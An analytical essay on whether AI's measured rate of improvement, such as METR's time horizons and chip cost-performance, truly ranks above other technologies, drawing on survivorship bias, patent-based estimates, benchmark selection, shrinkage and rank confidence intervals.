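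A simplified version for technologies needs only one idea from gambling, that nobody gains on average from a fair game. Suppose that a technology's competitiveness follows a random walk with no drift on a log scale. It starts a distance x above a floor, and buyers abandon it for good if it ever touches the floor. Set the floor at zero. Because the walk is as likely to go up as down, the average position after T years, counting each abandoned technology as zero, is still x. If a share S of the technologies survive, the survivors have to make up that whole average between them, so their own average position is x/S. They have gained x/S − x in T years without any tendency to improve, which gives

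spurious rate = x(1 − S) / (S × T)

If buyers watch each walk continuously, the share of walks that survive is S = 2Φ(x / (K√T)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to ten years and a floor at x = 0.5, so buyers leave if the cost rises by 65%.

| Volatility (K) | Share that survives ten years | Survivors' average measured rate (true drift 0) |
|---|---|---|
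| 0.1 | 89% | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 0.113 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.269 |

Survivorship bias has a negligible effect at a volatility of 0.1. At 0.4, roughly the volatility of computer memory in Farmer and Lafond's table, the survivors seem to improve as fast as solar panels. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in finance, and it is another reason why fast-improving technologies tend to be volatile in the datasets.

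Survivorship bias can't be the main reason for the fastest measured rates, though. Moving the floor closer to the starting point raises the spurious rate, but never above about 1.25 × K/√T, where K is the volatility and T is the number of yearly changes. Over ten years, that limit is 0.4 times the volatility, whereas the fast technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table improve at between one and two times theirs. DNA sequencing has a volatility of 0.83 over 12 yearly changes, so survival from a driftless start would explain an average rate of at most 0.30, and the measured rate is 0.84. Survival also inflates the rate by less for a technology whose cost really is falling, because it is less likely to hit the floor.

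The minimum rate of improvement a product needs to survive also rises as its rivals improve. In a field where rivals improve at 0.4 a year, most survivors will have improved at 0.4 or more, and the slower products will have left the record. This raises the rates on a list of survivors even if luck plays no part.

Survivorship bias should also make technologies appear to improve more slowly as they age. Brown and colleagues found that markets that survive have higher average returns near the beginning of their records than near the end. A market is most likely to fail early, when its price is still close to the floor below which it would not survive, so the survivors are the ones that rose early. Woo and Magee compared early and later rates of improvement for 18 products in the MIT collection and found no systematic difference, which is evidence against a large effect there. However, 18 products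 are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and some of the early records contain only a handful of points.

How much survivorship bias matters depends on how many cases fail, and economists have argued about this for the American stock market. Shares there have beaten safe investments by about 6% a year, which seems too much. Atkins (2023), in *The Perils of Advocacy*, a review of common statistical mistakes, argues that survivorship bias helps to explain the gap. Many economies were in similar shape in the 1920s. Argentina's then stagnated and Poland's stock market closed for decades, while the American economy did best and is now the one people study most.

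Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, disagree. They derived a relationship between a market's chance of surviving and the size of the bias, and concluded that a large bias requires an unrealistically high chance of failure. Under the formula above, for example, three out of four markets would have to fail to create a spurious 0.06 a year over fifty years, with a floor at 37% of the starting price (x = 1).

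A failure rate of that size is easier to believe for technologies than for national stock markets, because many products never find lasting buyers, while stock markets seldom vanish. The whole correction depends on S, which is unknown because no one has counted the failures.

### What mutual funds can teach about the size of the bias

Researchers can measure survivorship bias directly in mutual funds, because they can recover the records of funds that closed. Atkins cites a study by Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens of American share funds from 1993 to 2006. Leaving out the funds that closed raised the average return by 1.57 percentage points a year, which was enough to make funds that did worse than a passive benchmark seem to beat it.

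A bias of 0.016 a year could reorder many of the slow technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table, but it would barely change AI's position, because even AI's slowest rate, 0.26 for computation per dollar, is well inside the gap between 0.12 and 0.36.

The bias could be larger for technologies than for stock markets, since it grows with volatility. Merton put the volatility of the American stock market at about 0.20 a year, and the five fast technologies have volatilities from 0.24 to 0.83. The table above suggests that the bias for a technology at the top of that range is several times larger than for a stock market at the same distance from the floor.

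A more basic weakness of the parallel is that a technology can die while it improves quickly. Funds close because their returns are poor, so dead funds had lower returns than surviving ones almost by definition. Buyers care whether a technology is better or cheaper than the alternative, which depends on its current level, not its rate of improvement. A storage device whose cost falls by 30% a year will still lose its market if a rival starts out at a tenth of the price. A slow technology with no rival can survive for centuries. Candles are one of the slowest-improving domains in the patent data, and people still buy them. For technologies, the covariance between improvement rate and inclusion in a dataset could therefore be positive or negative.

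A record can lose successes as well as failures, as happened with an Indian share index of 250 smaller companies. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2025) reconstructs nine years of the index's membership. Of the 1,437 companies that had ever belonged to it, 16.1% had disappeared from the exchange, 33.2% had become too small for the index, and 33.1% too large. Current members had returned 26.17% a year, against 21.23% for all 1,437, a difference of 0.04 on the log scale.

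The companies that outgrew the index resemble technologies that improve until their old unit no longer fits. These companies were as common as the ones that shrank, yet the overall bias was positive. The figures are rough because Ranse had no official list of past members and reconstructed it from the value of shares traded, with an estimated accuracy of 85 to 90%. But they show that a collection can lose many of its fast cases, and that someone who looks only for failures won't notice.

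### What the gaps do to AI's rank

If technologies are missing from a dataset because they improved slowly, AI's rank is unaffected but its percentile is understated. Omitting a technology that improved faster than AI makes both AI's rank and its percentile look better than they should.

AI's rate of 0.26 for computation per dollar is a better test than its faster rates, because five technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table improve faster than that. The table below ranks it on their list of 53 technologies, on the full 66, and on two hypothetical extensions.

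| Comparison list | Rank of AI chips | Share of the list that is slower |
|---|---|---|
| 53 improving technologies | 6th | 91% |
| All 66 | 6th | 92% |
| All 66 and 100 minerals with flat prices | 6th | 97% |
| All 66 and five missing fast technologies | 11th | 86% |

Restoring the 13 dropped technologies raises AI's percentile by about two points, and adding the minerals raises it by another five, but neither changes its rank. All the known omissions therefore make AI's percentile too low, and only unknown ones could lower its rank. Five missing technologies that improved faster than AI chips, for example, would lower the chips by five places. METR's time horizon, at 1.29 a year, ranks first on both of Farmer and Lafond's lists and would stay first however many minerals were added.

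Clear cases of technologies that improved quickly but were soon abandoned are hard to find, because few people recorded the performance of technologies that the datasets' rules would exclude. The closest example is one that survived, the CT scanner, which improved faster in its first five years than AI's time horizon has since 2019. If hospitals had stopped buying scanners in 1976, neither dataset would be likely to include them, and the comparison would have one fewer technology that started faster than AI.

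A single long series may also combine many short-lived technologies. Magee's group tracks whole domains, so successive generations of disk drives appear as one long series. If each generation counted as a separate technology, the lists would contain many more fast entries with short records.

The existing records give little sign that fast technologies tend to drop out early. The five fast technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table have a median of 20 yearly observations, compared with between 22 and 23 for the 18 slower technologies that aren't chemicals. This is weak evidence, because a technology that dropped out before its eighth year isn't in the table.

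None of the 66 technologies improved faster than 1.29, which gives a rough limit on how common faster ones could be. In a random draw of 66, the chance of finding none would be below 5% if more than 4.4% of all technologies improved faster than that. If fast technologies were only half as likely as others to get into the table, the limit would rise to 8.5%, and at a quarter as likely, to about 16%. AI can therefore be first on the list even if one technology in twelve, or one in six, has improved faster without being recorded. Such a large share is improbable on other grounds, but the list can't rule it out.

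### Rates estimated from patents

Singh and colleagues tried to avoid the recording problem by using patents to estimate improvement rates for technologies that nobody had measured. Almost every technology has patents, even if it has no price history.

Singh and colleagues began with 5.1 million American patents granted between 1976 and the middle of 2015. Each patent carries codes from an American and an international classification system, and every pairing of an American code with an international one is a possible domain. More than half of the 284,472 pairs had no patents in common. The researchers discarded a pair if its overlap was smaller than chance would produce. Image projectors and electrical switchboards, for example, shared two patents, when random labelling would have given about nine. They assigned each patent that fell into several overlaps to the largest one, and kept the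 domains with at least 100 patents. That left 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents.

To estimate a rate, they used the way patents cite each other. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Citation habits differ between fields and years, so they compared each patent with 1,000 shuffled versions of the network, in which every patent kept the same number of citations, the same ages of cited and citing patents, and the same share within its own field. They then ranked each patent against others granted in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for a domain, X, goes into an equation:

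estimated rate = e^(6.217 × X − 4.974) × a correction factor

The correction factor converts an estimate made on a log scale into an average rate. The two constants come from a regression on the 30 technologies for which Magee's group had measured rates. In earlier work with a similar centrality measure, the correlation between centrality and the logarithm of the measured rate was 0.8.

The estimates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for software that manages computer networks. Software is central to all 20 of the fastest domains. The average is 19%, and 83% of the domains improve at less than 25% a year. So do 92% of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, but only a little more than half of the 28 domains that the MIT group measured. If the patent estimates are roughly right, the MIT group's measured list heavily over-represents fast technologies,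 and Farmer and Lafond's list somewhat over-represents slow ones.

For single domains, the estimates are much less reliable than for the distribution as a whole. Some of the largest domains roughly match technologies with measured rates:

| Domain | Estimate from patents | Measured rate of a similar technology |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor devices | 0.43 | 0.50 (transistors) |
| Solid-state memory | 0.41 | 0.45 (DRAM) |
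| Fibre-optic transmission | 0.45 | 0.65 (optical data transmission) |
| Magnetic storage | 0.20 | 0.58 (hard disk drives) |
| Internal-combustion engines | 0.14 | 0.057 (combustion engines) |
| Electric motors | 0.09 | 0.031 (electric motors) |

The matches are loose and the measured rates use different units, but the estimates are too low for the fast technologies and too high for the slow ones, by up to a factor of three. This is expected from a regression with a correlation of 0.8, which pulls its predictions towards the middle. Estimating the scatter from the spread of the measured rates gives errors of similar size, with a 95% range of nearly a factor of three on either side of a typical prediction.

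The software estimates lie outside the range in which the method has been checked against measurements. The fastest technology in the training set, optical data transmission, improves at 0.65 a year, which corresponds to a centrality of about 0.73, ignoring the correction factor. The estimate for network management, 2.29, corresponds to 0.93. Because the equation is exponential, each extra 0.1 of centrality multiplies the estimated rate by 1.86, so a moderate difference in citations produces an estimate 3.5 times the highest rate in the training data.

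Calibration also reintroduces survivorship bias. The 30 training technologies lasted, kept the same unit of measurement and attracted researchers who collected decades of data. They account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the coverage but treat the relationship between centrality and speed as general. That relationship may well differ in software, whose patents could be central because every industry uses software, whether or not it improves quickly. Nobody can test this without measured rates for software, and the lack of those rates was the reason for using patents.

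The top estimates are hard to believe. Singh and colleagues write the improvement rate as an exponent, so 228.8% means improvement by a factor of e^2.288, or almost tenfold, every year. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 10²⁰. Nordhaus put the improvement in computing since manual calculation at no more than a factor of 76 trillion, about a millionth as much. Network software has become much better, but it is difficult to say what about it could have improved that much.

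The top of the list also changes with details of the procedure. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates, the rates of individual domains changed by as much as 76 percentage points, although the average moved by less than half a point. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which covers the same research, gives a top rate of 216% and names systems for exchanging information over several channels as the fastest domain. The preprint ranks that domain second, at 213.9%. MIT News also reports that the researchers have founded a company to develop the method, so they have a commercial interest in its accuracy.

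A census of patents can still miss small technologies. More than 11,000 overlaps had fewer than 100 patents each, and Singh and colleagues say that some of them may contain important emerging technologies. These small overlaps are the most likely places to find a technology that improved quickly but was soon abandoned. The patent data also end in 2015, before the language models behind AI's current rates of improvement existed.

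Taken literally, the patent estimates rank AI's time horizon 21st at best, because its rate is 1.29 and the 20 fastest domains all have estimated rates of 1.42 or more. It would still be ahead of about 98% of the list if few other domains exceed it. The percentages are exponents, and reading them as ordinary yearly growth would convert the top estimate of 228.8% to a log rate of 1.19 and put AI first.

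Even read literally, AI's rank of 21st partly reflects how patent offices divide up technology. The 20 fastest domains come from 12 American patent classes, and three of those domains cover separate parts of computer-network management. Farmer and Lafond removed such near-duplicates before ranking. At the slow end, a domain for hammocks and camping equipment, with 115 patents, counts as much towards AI's percentile as semiconductor devices, with 233,828.

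## How AI's own measures are chosen

People began to rank AI's improvement against that of transistors and solar panels after AI had improved quickly for several years. A technology that enters a comparison because of its recent speed has probably had some good luck, as has one that lasted long enough to leave a record. AI's measures are also selected, since researchers have created thousands of benchmarks and only a few become charts that people compare with Moore's law.

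Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting METR's time-horizon chart on X, and cites a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the chart introduced many people to the argument that AI will matter. The chart's popularity doesn't show that it tracks AI's ability well. Capability has no natural scale, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, so nobody can check whether the popular measures rise faster than the ability they are meant to track.

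### Benchmarks that drop out of use

Few AI benchmarks have enough results to show a usable curve of progress. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results from 2008 to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using Papers With Code, an online repository of published results. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. To study the shape of progress, they needed at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks (17%) met that condition.

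Some of the 654 benchmarks have more than one metric, so they gave 1,079 curves, which an algorithm sorted into three groups by shape. In 460 curves (43%) the record rose more or less continuously, in 378 (35%) it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 (22%) it stayed flat for a while and then jumped. These shares are rough, because Ott and colleagues estimate that the repository held only about a third of all record-setting results. They based that estimate on 14 record-setting papers found in a sample of 365.

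Language-model benchmarks wear out quickly too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60. They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models and their scores are near the highest that anyone has observed. They measure this by comparing the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the expected noise:

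R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the calculation treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n. On a test with 10,000 questions, for example, the difference between scores of 95% and 93% has a standard error of 3.4 points. R is then 0.60 and the index 0.70.

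The count of 29 depends on choices like the square root. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how much weight they gave to test size, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed at the same level on their five-level saturation scale, although the benchmarks' order hardly changed. Their sample also leaves out many failures. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers but dropped any that appeared in fewer than five reports, so a benchmark that developers tried once and abandoned had little chance of being included.

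Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its widely cited Intelligence Index, and those tests now change quickly. By late 2026, its *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed nine current tests and 14 "legacy" ones. One legacy test is GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions behind the estimate that better algorithms cut prices 3.22-fold a year. Changing the tests can also change how models rank. According to Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place in October 2026 and lost that place when the index changed about a week later.

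How dropping a test affects AI's measured rate of improvement depends on why its curve went flat. A test scored out of 100 has to flatten near the top even if models keep improving, so dropping a saturated test removes a false slowdown. But if the best models are stuck at 30%, the flat curve may reflect slow progress, in which case dropping the test biases AI's rate upward. Ott and colleagues note that a curve can also flatten because researchers lost interest. Their 378 flat curves mix all of these cases, and Akhtar and colleagues say it is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation. The 241 curves that stalled and then jumped show that dropping a stagnant test can also hide fast progress.

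The effect on record length is clearer. AI's records are short partly because benchmarks stop being useful, and a series that follows one benchmark can't outlast it. The oldest of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied was 114 months old, or nine and a half years.

### Trends that nobody publishes

Critics have also found METR's trend suspiciously tidy. The models that set its records did so for different reasons, such as greater scale, training on human feedback, or reasoning at length, and the companies behind them had much less money in 2019 than in 2025. Yet the line through them is nearly straight, so perhaps many people tried different ways of measuring AI progress and only those who found a neat line published it.

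Part of the reply is that luck isn't needed to explain why the line rises, since the computation, money and data that go into AI models have all grown over time. This doesn't explain why the line is straight. Another reply is that it isn't very straight, because progress has been faster since 2024, and that the early points are too uncertain to constrain the line much. GPT-3's horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 30 seconds and still be close to the trend. GPT-2's two-second horizon is even less certain, and a fourfold error in it would change the seven-year rate by 0.20.

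*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests whether the trend depends on how METR analysed its data. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some of these times come from very few attempts or from a guess. Each of several ways of allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

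This is good evidence that METR didn't find the trend through a lucky choice of analysis. It doesn't show how many other measures people tried and left unpublished. If people published only the fastest of several measures, the published rate would be too high. With five independent measures, each with a standard error of 0.35 (the random-walk figure for the time horizon), the fastest would on average be 0.41 above the true rate. Measures of the same AI models share most of their random error, so the real bias would be smaller. Choosing the measure with the smoothest trend instead would leave the rate about right but understate the volatility, making the interval around the rate too narrow.

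There are some signs that METR publishes untidy results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations in November 2026 and reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these are single results with no earlier ones to compare them with, so they don't give a rate of improvement to rank.

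Companies also hold evidence that the public can't see. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR also warned that the index it used may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

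*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks in general have the same problem, because they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. It estimates that, on real research work, AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and tasks of about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

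A large gap in level doesn't have to mean a large gap in the rate of improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for its coding agents on real research tasks, estimated by the time people would need:

| Length of task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to these four figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a log rate of about 1.7, inside the range of METR's own estimates. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate of about 0.4. Both rates are crude because each curve is fitted to only two points. The 80% figures are also far below the shortest task in the table, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the growth rate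 on real work may vary fourfold with the required reliability, which barely affected it on METR's tasks.

### Charts that follow only the record-holders

METR fits its trend to models that were the best available when they came out. This is reasonable if the question is what AI can do at its best, but it interacts with measurement error. When several models are about equally good, the one with the luckiest measurement looks best and sets the record. The first model in a series has no rivals, so its error is zero on average. The resulting bias is roughly

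bias in the rate = s × (c at the end − c at the start) / T

where s is the standard deviation of the measurement error, T is the length of the record in years, and c is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several equal rivals is expected to exceed the average. For one model c is 0, for five it is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54.

METR's horizons may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which makes s about 0.35. If the latest record-holder is the luckiest of five equally capable models, the estimated rate since 2019 is too high by 0.06 a year, and a rate measured over two years is too high by 0.20 a year. These overestimates are probably upper limits, because most of METR's errors affect all models alike.

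Triulzi and Magee also fitted their rates only to record-breaking products, so comparing AI with the MIT collection removes some of this bias. Some remains because the typical MIT series is about five times as long as AI's, so the same error adds only about 0.01 a year to the MIT rate. Most of the MIT measures also divide performance by cost, weight or volume, whereas an AI model can set a time-horizon record by using far more computation than its predecessor.

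The bias from measuring AI by its records mostly does not cancel in a comparison with Farmer and Lafond's list, because the list's series follow a product's cost each year, whether or not that cost is a new low. Bad years lower the rate of improvement in those series, whereas a record can stall but never get worse.

### Measures picked for their past success

In any decade, some fields advance quickly while others advance slowly, and people tend to remember and chart the fast ones. When those fields return to a more ordinary pace, their charts show a slowdown even if progress across all fields hasn't changed. Economists who believe technological progress has slowed often point to the slowdown in Moore's law, but transistor counts became famous because they had grown so quickly. Forty years from now, solar panel prices could mislead people in the same way.

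This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a case picked for an extreme value to look less extreme later. It weakens the evidence from Moore's law, but one can still think, on other grounds, that progress has slowed. Successful fields also don't always regress. Vaccines, for example, were already among medicine's greatest successes when the Covid-19 vaccines arrived.

If AI follows the usual pattern, its time horizon should grow more slowly after the measure became famous than before. So far it has grown faster. Kwa and colleagues published a doubling time of 207 days in March 2025. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days, which raises the log rate from 1.2 to 1.9 a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about 10× a year after METR's January 2026 update, compared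 with about 3× before 2024. But the post also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) will take up too large a share of computing budgets to keep expanding so quickly.

An acceleration can result from selection if the earlier period was unusually slow. METR raised this possibility about its finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. If progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, ordinary progress afterwards would look like an acceleration.

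### Correcting an extreme estimate

Statisticians correct for regression to the mean by moving an extreme estimate toward the average of its class, a method called shrinkage. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves:

corrected rate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × class average

w = V / (V + SE²)

V is the variance of the true rates among the technologies in the class, and SE is the standard error of the measured rate. If SE is zero, w is 1 and the best estimate is the measured rate. If SE is much larger than the spread of true rates within the class, w is close to 0 and the best estimate is close to the class average.

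Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies have an average rate of about 0.09 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so V is roughly 0.0196. (Part of that spread is measurement error, but only a small part.) AI's time horizon, treated as a random walk, has a rate of 1.35 and a standard error of 0.35:

w = 0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.1225) = 0.138

corrected rate = 0.138 × 1.35 + 0.862 × 0.09 = 0.26

The correction lowers AI's rate, which led the table by a wide margin, to about the same as that of AI chips. The rate for DNA sequencing, which is also noisy, falls from 0.84 to 0.28, while the rate for transistors falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. AI ranks sixth when every rate is corrected the same way. This result depends heavily on the standard error of AI's rate. METR's published interval is much narrower and implies a standard error of about 0.11, which gives a corrected rate of 0.85 and keeps AI in first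 place.

The corrected rate of 0.26 is hard to believe. METR's horizon grew 9,600-fold between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a true rate of 0.26 would mean that luck accounted for a factor of about 1,600 of that growth.

### Which class AI belongs to

The formula works best when rates in the class follow a normal distribution, but Farmer and Lafond's rates have a long upper tail. DNA sequencing's rate is more than five standard deviations above the average, which should almost never happen among 66 draws from a normal distribution. When very fast technologies occasionally occur, a very high measured rate is more likely to be real, and the correction should be smaller.

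Taking the logarithm of each rate makes the tail much less extreme. Only positive rates have logarithms, so the class is limited to the 53 improving technologies. Their typical rate is about 0.07, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.4. AI's standard error on this scale is about 0.26 (0.35 divided by 1.35), so w rises to 0.92 and the corrected rate is 1.05.

The other objection is that AI has little in common with polyester or milk. It runs on chips and processes information, so its natural class might be Farmer and Lafond's four hardware technologies: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Their average is far higher, at 0.47, but they are also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The formula therefore trusts the class average even more, and puts a weight of only 6% on AI's own record. Adding DNA sequencing to the class raises the average and doubles the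 spread:

| Class | Average rate | Weight on AI's own rate | Corrected rate | AI's rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 66 technologies | 0.09 | 14% | 0.26 | 6th |
| 53 improving technologies, log scale | 0.07 | 92% | 1.05 | 1st |
| Four hardware technologies | 0.47 | 6% | 0.52 | 2nd |
| Four hardware technologies and DNA sequencing | 0.55 | 21% | 0.72 | 1st |

In the hardware class, AI ranks second, about 0.01 behind hard disks, a gap too small to be meaningful given the errors. The class's four technologies are also far too few to estimate the spread of their rates reliably. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.05 to 0.34, and AI's corrected rate ranges from 0.49 to 0.90 depending on which value in that interval is correct.

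The log scale is the most defensible of these choices because it allows for a technology that improves as fast as DNA sequencing. But it still treats AI's time horizon as if it were a cost. AI chips fit the class better. Their rate of 0.26 falls to about 0.23 if the class is all 66 technologies and rises to about 0.33 if it is only the hardware. Either way, they stay in the gap between polyester fibre and laser diodes.

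## The confidence interval on AI's rank

Shrinkage gives AI a single corrected rank. A rank interval instead lists every rank that the data cannot rule out at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. An interval of 1 to 4 means AI may be improving faster than every other technology on the list, or more slowly than up to three of them.

Nobody seems to have published a confidence interval for AI's rank among technologies. Researchers already use methods for computing such intervals to compare AI models with each other, as in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) and *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). These methods work equally well on the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table.

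### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Counting the technologies whose error bars overlap AI's is not a sound way to judge how uncertain AI's rank is, because two rates can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap. *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* (Wright, Klein and Wieczorek, 2019) describes the strong temptation to treat overlap in such charts as proof that two values don't differ significantly.

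Two rates can differ significantly even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the rates have standard errors s₁ and s₂, their intervals overlap unless the rates differ by more than 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂). But two independent errors are unlikely to both be large and in opposite directions, so the standard error of the gap is only √(s₁² + s₂²), and the gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 times that. If both standard errors equal s, the gap is significant above 2.77s, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.92s.

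Counting overlapping confidence intervals gives AI a wider range of possible ranks than testing the gaps between rates. If training efficiency improves 3× a year (a log rate of 1.10), measured over ten yearly changes with a volatility of 0.85, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 1.71. That overlaps the intervals of all five fast technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table, so counting overlaps would put AI anywhere from 1st to 6th. But AI's lead over computer memory (DRAM) is 2.35 times the standard error of the gap, above the 2.23 needed for significance, and its lead over laser diodes is also significant. Testing the gaps therefore leaves only three technologies that could rank above AI, which puts it between 1st and 4th.

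The shortcut can also make a ranking look too certain. Any of the 66 pairs of bars could be separated by luck, and the bars are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

### Counting faster and slower technologies

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, worked out a better method for ranking American neighbourhoods by how far poor children rise in income, and countries by school test scores. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

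1. Subtract each other technology's rate from AI's, which gives 66 differences.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all 66 intervals contain their true values at the same time with 95% probability.
3. Count the intervals that lie entirely below zero (F technologies are significantly faster than AI) and those that lie entirely above it (S technologies are significantly slower).
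4. Report the ranks from F + 1 to 67 − S, since AI and the other technologies make 67.

If all 66 intervals contain the true differences, then the F technologies are faster than AI and the S technologies are slower, so AI can't rank better than F + 1 or worse than 67 − S. The rank interval can therefore be wrong only when at least one of the 66 intervals is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each technology that isn't significantly different from AI could rank above or below it, so it adds one place to the interval.

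A small example from Mogstad and colleagues has five areas:

| Area | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Estimated rank | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

Albany has by far the most precise estimate, but its rank is still uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise. AI's rank likewise depends on how precisely researchers have measured its rivals' rates of improvement, and DNA sequencing, its nearest rival, has the largest standard error in Farmer and Lafond's table (0.24).

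These intervals can overturn practical conclusions. An experiment in Seattle helped poor families move to areas whose estimated mobility was in the top third of the county. Mogstad and colleagues found that those areas didn't have significantly higher mobility than the rest, so their high estimates may have been due to chance.

Separate error bars can be used to rank technologies if they are wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once. Any two bars that don't overlap then belong to technologies whose rates differ. But in simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, this approach usually gave wider rank intervals than testing the differences directly, sometimes more than twice as wide.

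### One rank or all of them

An interval for AI's rank alone (a marginal interval) requires comparing AI with the 66 other technologies. A joint set of intervals covers the ranks of all 67 technologies at once, so it has to allow for error in all 2,211 pairs. Joint intervals are at least as wide as marginal ones. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) builds joint intervals from John Tukey's standard test of all pairs.

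Whether a marginal or a joint interval is right for AI depends on why people are asking about its rank. A marginal interval is valid for a technology chosen before anyone looked at the results, but it doesn't protect against choosing one because it came out on top, as *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* points out for AI models. Joint intervals do, because they all hold at once, whichever one a reader picks out afterwards. People are interested in AI partly because it improves fast, which is an argument for the joint interval. But they would probably want to know its rank even if it were 20th, and in that case a marginal interval would be enough.

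A third kind of result is the set of technologies that could be the fastest. In a joint set of intervals, these are the technologies whose intervals include rank 1. AI's own interval doesn't identify this set, since AI could have an interval of 1 to 2 while several other technologies also remain candidates for first place.

### AI among 66 technologies

The worked example uses the efficiency gain of 3× a year over ten yearly changes, with a volatility of either 0.40 or 0.85. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line predicts 0.86 at this speed and their curve predicts 0.54, so 0.40 describes an unusually steady technology. For each rival,

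lead in standard errors = (AI's rate − rival's rate) / √(K² / 10 + K_r² / n)

where K is AI's volatility, K_r is the rival's, and n is the rival's number of yearly changes. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If AI and a rival tended to have good years together, their errors would partly cancel and AI would be easier to tell apart from it. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, a free software package for rank intervals, allow for this by subtracting twice the covariance of the errors inside the square root.

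Because the volatilities are estimates, the lead has to exceed its standard error times a Student t multiplier instead of 1.96. The multiplier depends mostly on how much data there is for the noisier of the two series, which is often AI's. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to allow for many tests, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 66 comparisons has to be significant at the 0.076% level.

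The table covers AI's five fast rivals, the sixth-fastest technology and the slowest. The "needed" columns give the multiplier first without a correction, then with the Bonferroni correction.

| Rival | AI's lead | Lead in standard errors, K = 0.40 | Needed | Lead in standard errors, K = 0.85 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.26 | 0.96 | 2.12 / 4.12 | 0.72 | 2.09 / 4.00 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.52 | 3.56 | 2.13 / 4.20 | 1.87 | 2.22 / 4.71 |
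| Transistors | 0.60 | 4.53 | 2.21 / 4.64 | 2.21 | 2.25 / 4.90 |
| DRAM | 0.65 | 4.60 | 2.15 / 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.23 / 4.77 |
| Laser diodes | 0.74 | 4.88 | 2.12 / 4.14 | 2.63 | 2.21 / 4.65 |
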